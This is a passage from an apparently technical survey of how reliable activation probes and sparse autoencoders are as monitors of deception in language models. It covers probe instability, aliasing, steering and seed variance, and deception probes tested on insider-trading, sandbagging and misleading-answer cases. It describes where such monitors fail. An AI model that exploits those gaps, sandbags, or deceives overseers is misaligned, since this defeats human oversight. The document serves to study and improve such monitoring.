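*reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/kn)*

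where *M* is the variance due to real differences between models, *W* is the variance due to wordings ranking the models differently, *I* is the same for items, and *R* is the remainder.

The formula shows why adding test items barely improved reliability. With one pair of wordings and unlimited items, the last two terms vanish and the reliability is *M*/(*M* + *W*). Noël put this at 0.021, so *W*, the disagreement between wordings about how to rank the models, must be about 47 times *M*, the differences between the models themselves. Adding items doesn't change *W*, which only more wordings can shrink.

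Whether larger models appear better at detecting tests depends on the contrasting prompt a researcher chooses. Noël compared four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, always using the same evaluation prompt, which described a monitored trial. Scores rose with size when the contrasting prompt described an agent halfway through a job (correlation 0.94), but fell when it described a private chat (−0.82). A prompt about a commercial service showed almost no trend (−0.02). Across all 36 prompt pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction of the trend, and both results fall within the range of these correlations.

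Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends were not just noise. Noël calculated each trend separately on two halves of the test items, and the two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so each wording produced a fairly repeatable trend. The trend also changed direction with the wording in two other families of models.

Averaging over many wordings would fix the unreliability, but it would not guarantee that the average measured the right thing. In Kishore's example of essay marking, every prompt and every model rewards long answers, so length counts as a real difference between essays and reliability goes up. Noël's test items have a similar weakness. A simple classifier based only on which words occurred could tell the two groups of items apart with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël scrambled the labels behind a published set of directions, so that the directions could no longer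 represent being tested, the directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

An operator can't use these figures to draw conclusions about a single reply, or even use the cosine of 0.37 to work out how often two of the probes would disagree. If activations varied equally in all directions, the two sets of readings would correlate at 0.37, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The two sets of weights that gave the refund reply scores of 1.6 and 0.4 have a cosine of 0.84, but they agreed exactly on every reply the company had labelled. To learn about single cases, a researcher would have to measure the replies themselves, as Kishore does with pieces of writing.

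The 0.8% is also only a rough estimate of the effect's size because it comes from four models, and it depends on how varied Noël's prompts were. In the three model families Noël tested, the reliability with one pair of wordings ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. Even the highest is far below the 0.8 that researchers usually want.

### One probe on two runs

A single probe can also give different readings of the same text, because rounding errors in the activations depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order can depend on how many requests it is processing together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether this matters with 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri ran the models on batches of 4, 8 or 16 texts, in 32-bit or either of two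 16-bit formats, and compared each probe's decisions on the same text between runs.

Probes that read the end of the prompt gave nearly identical results from run to run. In bfloat16, the less precise of the two 16-bit formats, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by around 1%. Over all the comparisons, the probes' scores on two runs had a correlation of 1.000 to three decimals, and 0.076% of decisions flipped, or about one in 1,300. With 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 decisions.

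Probes that read text the model is writing are less stable:

| Where the probe reads | Correlation between scores on two runs | Decisions that flipped | Flips when the runs produced the same tokens | Flips when the tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.990 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.978 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.961 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

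A model picks each token by comparing scores for many candidates, and the top two are often almost tied. A rounding difference can then change which token the model picks, and the text diverges from there. With bfloat16, changing the batch size made two runs diverge by the 20th token in a quarter of cases. When the tokens stayed the same, the probes' decisions hardly ever changed.

Khatri concludes that the probe is stable but its input changes between runs. That seems fair for the refund reply, because if the model writes a different reply on the second run, one reply may be deceptive and the other honest, and the monitor should treat them differently. The conclusion is less reassuring for Khatri's own tests. There, the probes were supposed to classify the original review or message, which was the same on both runs, so if two yes-or-no decisions about it differ, one of them is wrong.

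An operator who looked only at accuracy and AUROC would miss most of these changes. At the 20th token, 2.76% of decisions flipped between runs, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because flips from right to wrong were usually offset by flips from wrong to right. AUROC changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

These were easy tasks with clear answers, and Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they work with stricter thresholds and harder cases. Commercial systems also process much larger batches. But the company can easily address this problem by saving the text of a reply and running it through the model again under fixed conditions before computing the score, or by using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size. For a fixed text, rounding adds negligible doubt compared with the choice of training data, which could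 reverse the ranking of nearly every pair of trials in Jayabahu's game.

### What more data can settle

Collecting more training data often makes an unreliable probe more reliable. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained to detect falsehoods kept getting better at catching sabotage by AI agents as the training set grew to 153,000 rows, with no sign of levelling off. Larger samples differ less by chance, so two probes trained on separate samples of the same kind should agree more closely as the samples grow.

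In some studies, though, chance was not the main problem. In Noël's, the direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive, with a simple factual statement standing in for the model's reply. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the set of facts for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

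These shares depend on how different the options were, and the facts were all fairly similar. A developer who adds another thousand facts of the same sort is in the same situation. Changing the instructions can make a much larger difference. On a test in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard pair of instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair written about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* likewise found that eight earlier probes differed most in what their training data contained.

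The company therefore needs data that distinguishes the competing properties. For a known nuisance such as the food opinion, it can balance the training set. More reviews with the old 90% mix would only let the probe learn the factor of 81 more accurately. For a dependence on wording, it can train with many different wordings. Resolving aliasing requires cases in which the two properties have different labels, and these may be hard to find.

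Jayabahu works out how hard for probes that learn from honest and deceptive instructions. The label says which instruction the model received, but the operator wants to know whether the model lied. Consider only trials on which the deceptive instruction really asks for a lie, half of them with each instruction. Under the honest instruction, the two labels agree whenever the model tells the truth. Under the deceptive one, they agree whenever it lies. The share of trials on which they agree is therefore

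*agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]*

Only the remaining trials can show which property a probe follows. If a researcher wants at least 25 of them, which is the minimum Jayabahu uses, the number of trials to collect is on average 25 divided by the share that disagree:

| Model and instruction | Lies when told to be honest | Lies when told to deceive | Agreement | Trials needed |
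|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard instruction | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% | about 120 |
| Gemma-2-9B, milder instruction | 0% | 89.0% | 94.5% | about 450 |
| Gemma-2-9B, standard instruction | 0% | 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

The more consistently a model follows instructions, the harder it is to find out what a probe detects. Jayabahu trained probes on several wordings of the instructions, then tested whether they could distinguish trials where Gemma lied as instructed from trials where it told the truth anyway, using a wording the probes had not seen. Only two of the five wordings produced enough trials of both kinds for this test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one wording, which is slightly better than guessing, and 0.080 for the other, which means the probe ranked most pairs of lying and truthful trials backwards.

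A company whose model has never been caught deceiving anyone is in the situation shown in the last row of the table. However many honest replies it collects, a probe for the truth and a probe for the answer the model was supposed to give will fit them equally well. To tell the two probes apart, the company would have to deliberately get the model to deceive, then hope that this deception looks the same in the activations as the kind it is worried about.

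## Whether sparsity or intervention can single out one score

When two scores fit the labelled replies equally well, the company could also require the score to belong to a sparse description of the activations, one that uses only a few concepts for each text. Or it could require that altering the activations along the score's direction changes what the model does.

### Concept scores without labels

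A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. For each token, the SAE takes 768 activations and describes them with 4,096 features, of which only 40 are active at a time. It works in two steps:

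*z = σ(Wh + c)*

*ĥ = Dz + b*

The first step computes a score for every feature, and σ sets all but the 40 largest to zero. The second multiplies each feature's direction (a column of *D*) by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts *W*, *D* and the offsets, without labels, until the rebuilt activations *ĥ* are close to the originals. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature scores highest and name it accordingly. A company could use the score of a feature named "deception" as a monitor.

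Of the ways to read activations, an SAE is the closest to factor analysis. The teachers wrote each pupil's marks as *Λξ + ε*. An SAE writes activations as *Dz* plus an offset and an error, so *D* corresponds to the loadings and *z* to the factor scores. In both cases the analyst observes only the total and has to infer its parts. But an SAE usually has more features than the activations have dimensions, whereas the school example had fewer abilities than exam papers. A trained SAE also computes its scores from the activations, so the scores have no equivalent of Guttman's hidden part, and any indeterminacy comes from which SAE the training produces.

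*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as latent variables that generate the activations, and gives a simple example of this freedom. Suppose an activation is low in half of all texts and high in the other half. Two different pairs of concepts could explain this. In the first, three quarters of texts contain concept A, which makes the activation low two thirds of the time, and the rest contain concept B, which always makes it high. In the second, half of texts contain concept C, which always makes the activation low, and the rest contain concept D, which always makes it high. Both pairs produce the same data, but a high activation leaves A and B equally likely under the first, while under the second it means the text certainly contains D.

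Sparsity can remove some of this freedom. Suppose some texts contain only one concept and lie at (2, 0), while others contain only another and lie at (0, 2). If an analyst rotates the axes by 45°, the first point becomes (1.41, −1.41) and the second (1.41, 1.41). Both sets of axes describe the points perfectly, but the rotated axes require two active features for every text instead of one. An analyst who prefers fewer active features would therefore choose the original axes. If the two concepts always occurred together in equal amounts, sparsity would not separate them, because the sparsest description would be a single feature that blends them.

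### The same data, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose direction was within about 46° of it (a cosine of at least 0.7).

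About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at around 8%. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer type.

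Most unstable features seem unimportant. Many respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. A deception feature might well be stable. But unstable features are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise reports that rare or context-specific features vary most between seeds. Deception is probably rare in the ordinary text researchers use to train SAEs, so a company would have to check that its deception feature recurs across seeds.

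Even if a feature has a convincing description, we still need to check whether it recurs with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated method could still find descriptions that predicted well when a feature would be active, but very few of those features recurred with another seed.

In GPT-2, the unstable features from one SAE were individually poor matches for those from another, but together the two sets spanned much the same subspace (set of directions). Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and confined the other 20 to a plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

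Similarly, two SAEs could both give a reply a large component in the plane of deception and unwelcomeness, but attribute different amounts of it to deception. The artificial data show that this can cause instability, but it may not cause all the instability in real models.

### When two runs have to agree

Two SAEs that learn the same directions can still give the same text different scores. Take four features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second. It is also the sum of the third and fourth, so both descriptions use two features. If the direction (1, 0) stands for deception, the deception score is 1.4 in one description and 0 in the other. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some sets of directions such differences are always possible, however accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations.

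They also prove a positive theorem. Consider two SAEs with direction tables *D* and *D′* and score lists *z* and *z′*, each with at most *k* nonzero scores. Suppose both meet four conditions:

- **Accurate reconstruction.** The squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations is at most *ε* for almost every input.
- **Distinct directions.** Take two independent inputs, and let *S* be the set of features active on at least one of them. With probability 1, every list of scores *v* that is zero outside *S* satisfies (1 − *δ*)‖*v*‖² ≤ ‖*Dv*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*v*‖², where ‖ ‖ means length.
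- **Varied combinations.** For any two features *i* and *j*, there is a positive probability that two independent inputs have *i* and no other active feature in common. There is also a positive probability that *i* is active on one input and *j* on the other, with no active feature in common.
- **Varied scores.** For every set of *k* features that occur together, there is a region *G* of possible scores with positive volume, and a constant *c* > 0. Given that those features are active, the probability that their scores fall in any measurable part of *G* is at least *c* times the volume of that part.

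Then there is a matrix *Π*, which only reorders features and reverses signs, such that

*‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D* and *‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε_z*

The bound on the scores holds with probability 1. Both error terms depend on *ε*, *δ*, *k* and the distribution of the data, and both shrink to zero as *ε* does if the rest stay fixed. Nelson and colleagues originally used a weaker condition on the variety of scores. They found that it was insufficient and strengthened it while translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

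*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a theorem like this applies to a real model only if the model's activations meet the conditions or a further result covers the violations. Real activations are not known to meet all four conditions. SAEs reconstruct them with substantial errors, and the theorem needs a small error on almost every input, not just on average. Nelson and colleagues measured how distinct the directions were in sets of 80 features likely to interfere with one another. For a standard SAE on Pythia, their average implies that *δ* would have to be at least 0.43 on some of those sets. They argue that the scores would lack variety only in pathological cases, but they have not proved it.

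They also checked directly whether separate runs agreed. The last column of this table gives the number of features active in both runs as a share of those active in either:

| Data | Type of SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Standard | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Artificial | Fully modified | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
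| Pythia | Standard | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia | Negative scores allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia | Fully modified | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full modification allows negative scores, penalises overlapping directions and computes the scores in several steps. On artificial data it made the runs agree almost perfectly, as expected from the theorem. On Pythia it gave the lowest reconstruction error but no better overlap than a standard SAE. Even at the best overlap, 0.63, two runs typically share about 31 of their 40 active features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes mostly from training, which settles on different imperfect solutions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes another sparse-coding method designed to give more consistent results.

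*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It assumes that each of a model's activations combines a few "atoms", and proves that even an SAE that has too few features and was trained on an unusual selection of texts approximately recovers some of them. The proof requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. An adjusted version allows one to be present whenever the other is. Neither version would help separate deception from unwelcomeness if the two always occurred together.

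Agreement between runs is also not enough for a monitor. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between getting the same representation every time and getting one that matches whatever produced the data. If two SAEs both had a feature for unwelcome deception, they would agree with each other, but both would be wrong about an honest refusal.

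The same paper has a theorem about the activations themselves. Suppose training always leads to models with the same outputs. Then the activations of two such models at an intermediate layer must match after a rotation, a reflection or a shift, with an error of at most

*c√(2L + L²)Δ*

Here *c* and *Δ* are constants that don't depend on the model, and *L* bounds how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. If those layers preserve distances exactly, *L* is zero and the match is exact. Whether they do is hard to test in a real network. Where they do, the remaining rotation only leaves the axes unfixed, but a company would still have to decide which direction to monitor.

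Independent component analysis (ICA) can sometimes choose the axes by looking for coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. This works only if the underlying components are not normally distributed, because a round cloud of normally distributed points looks the same from every angle. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, ICA achieved 25% of the improvement that researchers got by fitting the best rotation directly.

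### Altering the activations

Researchers can also experiment on the model while it runs. They can steer it by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, or ablate a direction by subtracting the activations' component along it. On this approach, the right direction for deception is the one that makes the model more deceptive when added and less deceptive when removed. The test might separate properties whose labels agree on every example, because they could still affect the model differently.

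Ablation reveals differences that a comparison of directions would miss. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features from SAEs with different seeds, then removed each feature and its match separately. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Li also copied SAEs, keeping the directions but shuffling the rules for computing the scores, and none of those pairs passed. These were vision models, so the percentages may differ for language models.

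Using the test to choose a monitor's direction is harder, because the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose one activation contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to remove the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But increasing the concept raises only the first activation, so the direction of change is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second activation, which does not contain the concept. The exam papers involved a similar distinction between a paper's loading and its weight in the best prediction of ability.

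In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three language models. They tried a range of directions between a near-optimal linear probe and the mean difference, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. For a fair comparison, they set each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

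The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Yet directions closer to the mean difference steered the model more strongly in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered about as well. All of these directions came from a formula, and ordinary trained probes may behave somewhat differently. Still, a company that chose its monitor by steering strength could easily choose a much worse detector.

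### Which features drive the answer

A probe direction can also combine features that affect the model with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true or false. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

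They then removed features or directions and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

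In the table, removing the probe's whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, which suggests that the model uses what the probe reads, despite the small overlap. Removing the features to which the answer seemed most sensitive had little effect, so the sensitivity ranking is a poor guide to causes. The experiment also shows that the features most aligned with a probe need not be the ones responsible for its direction's effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked high on both lists, most of the changed answers went from "true" to "false", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one layer of one model and does not identify a mechanism for deception.

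The list of features that a probe supposedly relies on can also depend on an arbitrary training setting. Tiwari and colleagues trained another truth probe several times with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probe trained with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the probe trained without a penalty.

Even when steering works, it also may not single out one direction. Suppose a model's answer depends on its activations only through 2*h₁* + *h₃*. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises this by 2, and so does adding (0, 1, 2), although the two directions are perpendicular. The refund reply has activations (0.8, −1.2, 2.0). If the company used the two directions as probes, with no offset, the reply would score 0.8 on the first and 2.8 on the second. With the threshold at 1.2, only the second would flag it.

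*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general. For weak steering, the change in a model's outputs is approximately *Jv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *J* is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each activation. If *Jv₀* = 0 for some *v₀*, then *v* and *v* + *v₀* have the same effect. But *J* varies from text to text, so a *v₀* that has no effect on one text may have an effect on another.

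Their main experiment is less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular components to steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour, and found that the generated texts scored almost the same. But steering with the perpendicular components alone produced 96% to 101% of the original scores, so the scoring method probably can't distinguish a random direction from the formality vector. It relied on word lists and simple features of style, and many texts scored near the maximum. The model's next-token choices are better evidence. The model chose the same token with and without the perpendicular component 81% to 96% of the time.

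### Indicators and causes

A defender of probes can reply that a monitor needs a reliable indicator, not a cause. The number of fire engines indicates the size of a fire, even though sending more engines would not make the fire bigger. Similarly, a probe could detect deception through activations that accompany it without affecting it.

Some evidence suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Sadeghi and Becker used only neutral text to fit maps between the activations of their three models, then transferred probes, which read a concept, and mean differences, which steer it. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by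 the criteria set in advance.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) also found that concepts were easier to read from a model than to change. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, so they could check which concepts each method recovered. Probes trained on labels identified the concepts much better than single SAE features, because SAEs usually spread one concept over many features. Steering a single SAE feature generally affected several concepts, even when the feature had seemed to respond to only one.

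The defender's reply seems right about detection, and poor steering alone should not disqualify a monitor. But accepting the reply means we can no longer use steering to choose between two scores that fit the same labels, since either could be a good indicator. The choice then depends on which score still indicates deception in new cases. Mueller and colleagues found that most methods, including probes trained on labels, got worse at identifying a concept once its correlation with another concept in the training data exceeded about 0.5.

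Evidence about causes could still help the company judge whether an indicator will keep working. A feature that the model needs in order to deceive would also be present in new kinds of deception, while one that only happened to accompany deception in the company's examples might not be. The ablation results for Gemma don't establish such a dependence, since the model gave the same answer to more than four fifths of the statements even with the whole truth direction removed.

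## What a deception score could be a score of

A company has to decide what an indicator of deception should detect before it can judge whether the indicator will stay accurate in new cases. Suppose the refund reply reads "No refund is available." At least six things could be wrong with this reply or the conversation around it, and the company would need different evidence to label each one.

### Six possible targets

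| Possible target | How it might arise here | What could settle the label without a probe |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | The policy allows a refund | The policy |
| A knowing falsehood | The model has just read the policy and denies it anyway | Evidence of what the model believes |
| A misleading truth | The model says that no refund is available today, when one will be tomorrow | What customers conclude from the reply |
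| An intention to deceive | The model wants the customer to give up | Whether the model would still say it if the customer's mistake no longer served its goal |
| A user's harmful request | The customer wants help claiming a refund on a stolen card | The text of the request |
| A model's own harmful aim | The model is diverting refunds to another account | Knowledge of what people trained or told the model to do, or its behaviour over many cases |

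A reply can easily have one of these properties without the others. If the company changed its policy yesterday and the model has seen only the old one, the reply may be false without being a lie. If the model wrongly believes that refunds are available but says they are not, the reply is true even though the model believes it is false.

Harmful requests are the easiest to label. People can agree on a rule and apply it to the text, even if they disagree about borderline cases, and the label doesn't depend on which model receives the request. The cyberattack monitors that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini target requests of this kind.

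Anyone who can look up the facts can label a statement false, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, which a model need not represent. The model's activations may therefore not encode whether a statement is false. They must encode refusal somewhere, because refusing to answer is the model's own decision.

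Intentions are harder to test for. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver believes to be false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) also defines deception for systems that may not have intentions, as behaviour that causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. This causal definition suggests the test in the table, but to run it, researchers would have to know the model's goals and change only the relevant part of the situation.

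A transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has a harmful aim. A model that deliberately diverts refunds may write the same thing as one that makes an accounting error. Researchers usually get around this by giving the model the aim themselves, through instructions or training. They then know how to label the transcript, provided the model has adopted the aim and isn't just playing a part.

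In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) regard labelling as the central obstacle. They argue that the field doesn't yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which are ones that people can confidently call deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. If nobody can label the transcripts, a high AUROC only shows that the probe's scores agree with whatever the developer used as a substitute, however many transcripts there are.

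### True statements that mislead

In an American perjury case, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

Berger quotes Smith and colleagues' assumption that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch all strategic deception, and uses this case against it. To test the assumption, Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that wasn't false. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than random choice would produce.

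Berger then trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and ran all three answers to each question through the models. One kind of probe learned from isolated statements and the other from statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. Each was tested in the same format:

| Model | Training format | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
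| Llama-3.1-8B | Isolated | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Isolated | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Isolated | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger emphasises the lower detection rate for misleading truths, which is a weakness in a deception monitor. But it is just as interesting that the rate was so high. The misleading answers weren't false, so a probe that responded only to falsehood should have flagged them about as often as the honest ones, but every probe flagged them at least twice as often.

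Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up something like deceptiveness, but they may instead have picked up bad answers. Some of the misleading answers don't address the question. For example, the answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes what African predators hunt. In the training dialogues, every false statement was also a bad answer, so a probe for bad answers would have fitted the labels equally well. Because Berger wrote the answers and ran them all through the models, the detection rates reflect how models process misleading text, which may differ from what happens when a model tries to mislead someone.

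### One signal or several

Much of the work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Its probe was trained on simple facts, such as the size of the blue whale, in the same way as the 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues later built. The 2025 paper reports that its probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). These tests had little to do with the training facts, so the result suggested that there might be a general signal of deception. However, the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later researchers found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

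Natarajan and colleagues tested whether more specific probes would do better. They took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and wrote a pair of instructions for each. On ten existing test sets, the generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Using the best of the 16 specific probes for each test set gave 0.797, but this figure is biased upward because they chose each probe by its result on that same set.

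For a fairer comparison, they generated new examples of each type and tested the probe designed for that type. The matched probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types and was among the three best for eight, compared with about three expected if matching made no difference. Targeting therefore helps, but for the other eight types at least three other probes did better than the matched one.

The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, so there were not 16 separate signals either. The scores for concealment, bluffing and overt lies formed a looser group, and the counterfeit probe stood apart from the rest.

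In one case, the generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information, but it truthfully answered a question about known software faults. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe classifies truth-telling as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe may instead detect the instructions, whether or not the model follows them, which would be another case of aliasing.

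In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), a probe trained on role-play again performed unevenly on other tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then described the activations with 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and searched for a few that would generalize to the other tests. Using 8 to 15 components on average, a probe whose weights were still trained only on role-play reached about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.83 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those two tests scored only slightly higher, at 0.936 and 0.869.

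The role-play data contained a signal that transfers, but ordinary training didn't isolate it. However, the search chose the components using labelled examples from each test, and a company that had such examples of the deception it feared could train on them directly. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without labels from the tests, the AUROC rose to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Only five components helped with more than one test.

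These results come from fairly small models, and neither extreme fits them well. Probes for different kinds of deception share part of their signal, which is why what a probe learns from examples about whales can help it detect deception about insider trading. But the probes also differ enough that a low score from one is weak evidence about kinds of deception it hasn't been tested on.

### Finding out what a model believes

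*Telling FIBS* takes on a narrower target, the knowing falsehood. It counts a reply as one if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context. This leaves out misleading truths and makes no claim about intentions, but it still requires some way of establishing belief. The paper accepts any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that the model has just received.
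- The model asserts it with high probability once researchers make the smallest change that removes a pressure to deny it, provided no other incentive interferes. The pressure must be one that, given the model's training, they would expect to produce the denial.
- The model performs well on training data that it could have learned to predict only by absorbing the statement.

All three kinds of evidence are proxies for belief. A model may overlook a line in a long document, or give a neutral answer only out of habit. It may also learn from training to behave as if something were true in one setting without treating it as true in others. But researchers can check each kind of evidence without using the probe, and most earlier work on deception lacked such an independent check.

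When the context supplies the evidence, anyone can label the lie by reading the transcript, and the same label works for every competent model. This let the researchers build a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. About three quarters of them add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, a model answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. All four combinations occur, including one in which the model lies and then admits it. The final reply in that case is honest, so a probe that flagged any conversation containing a lie would get it wrong.

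The researchers also balanced the two labels and controlled for length. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, as judged by another model, Claude Fable 5. The transcripts are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% contain any written reasoning. Other models or people wrote nearly all of the transcripts, so the probes learned mainly from activations a model produced while reading someone else's lies.

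Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal are therefore a harder test for these probes. In one such test, the researchers kept only the multiple-choice questions to which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They told the model that the answer key marked a different option. When it switched and argued for the new answer, they asked whether it would have answered the same way without the key, and inserted the reply "Yes." With the model's reasoning removed, their most flexible probe ranked almost every such lie above the honest replies in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

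This probe, called the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. It is usually run twice, once with "Yes." inserted as the reply to the follow-up question and once with "No.", and one score is subtracted from the other. The subtraction cancels anything about the model or the conversation that raises both scores equally.

### The same denial from two models

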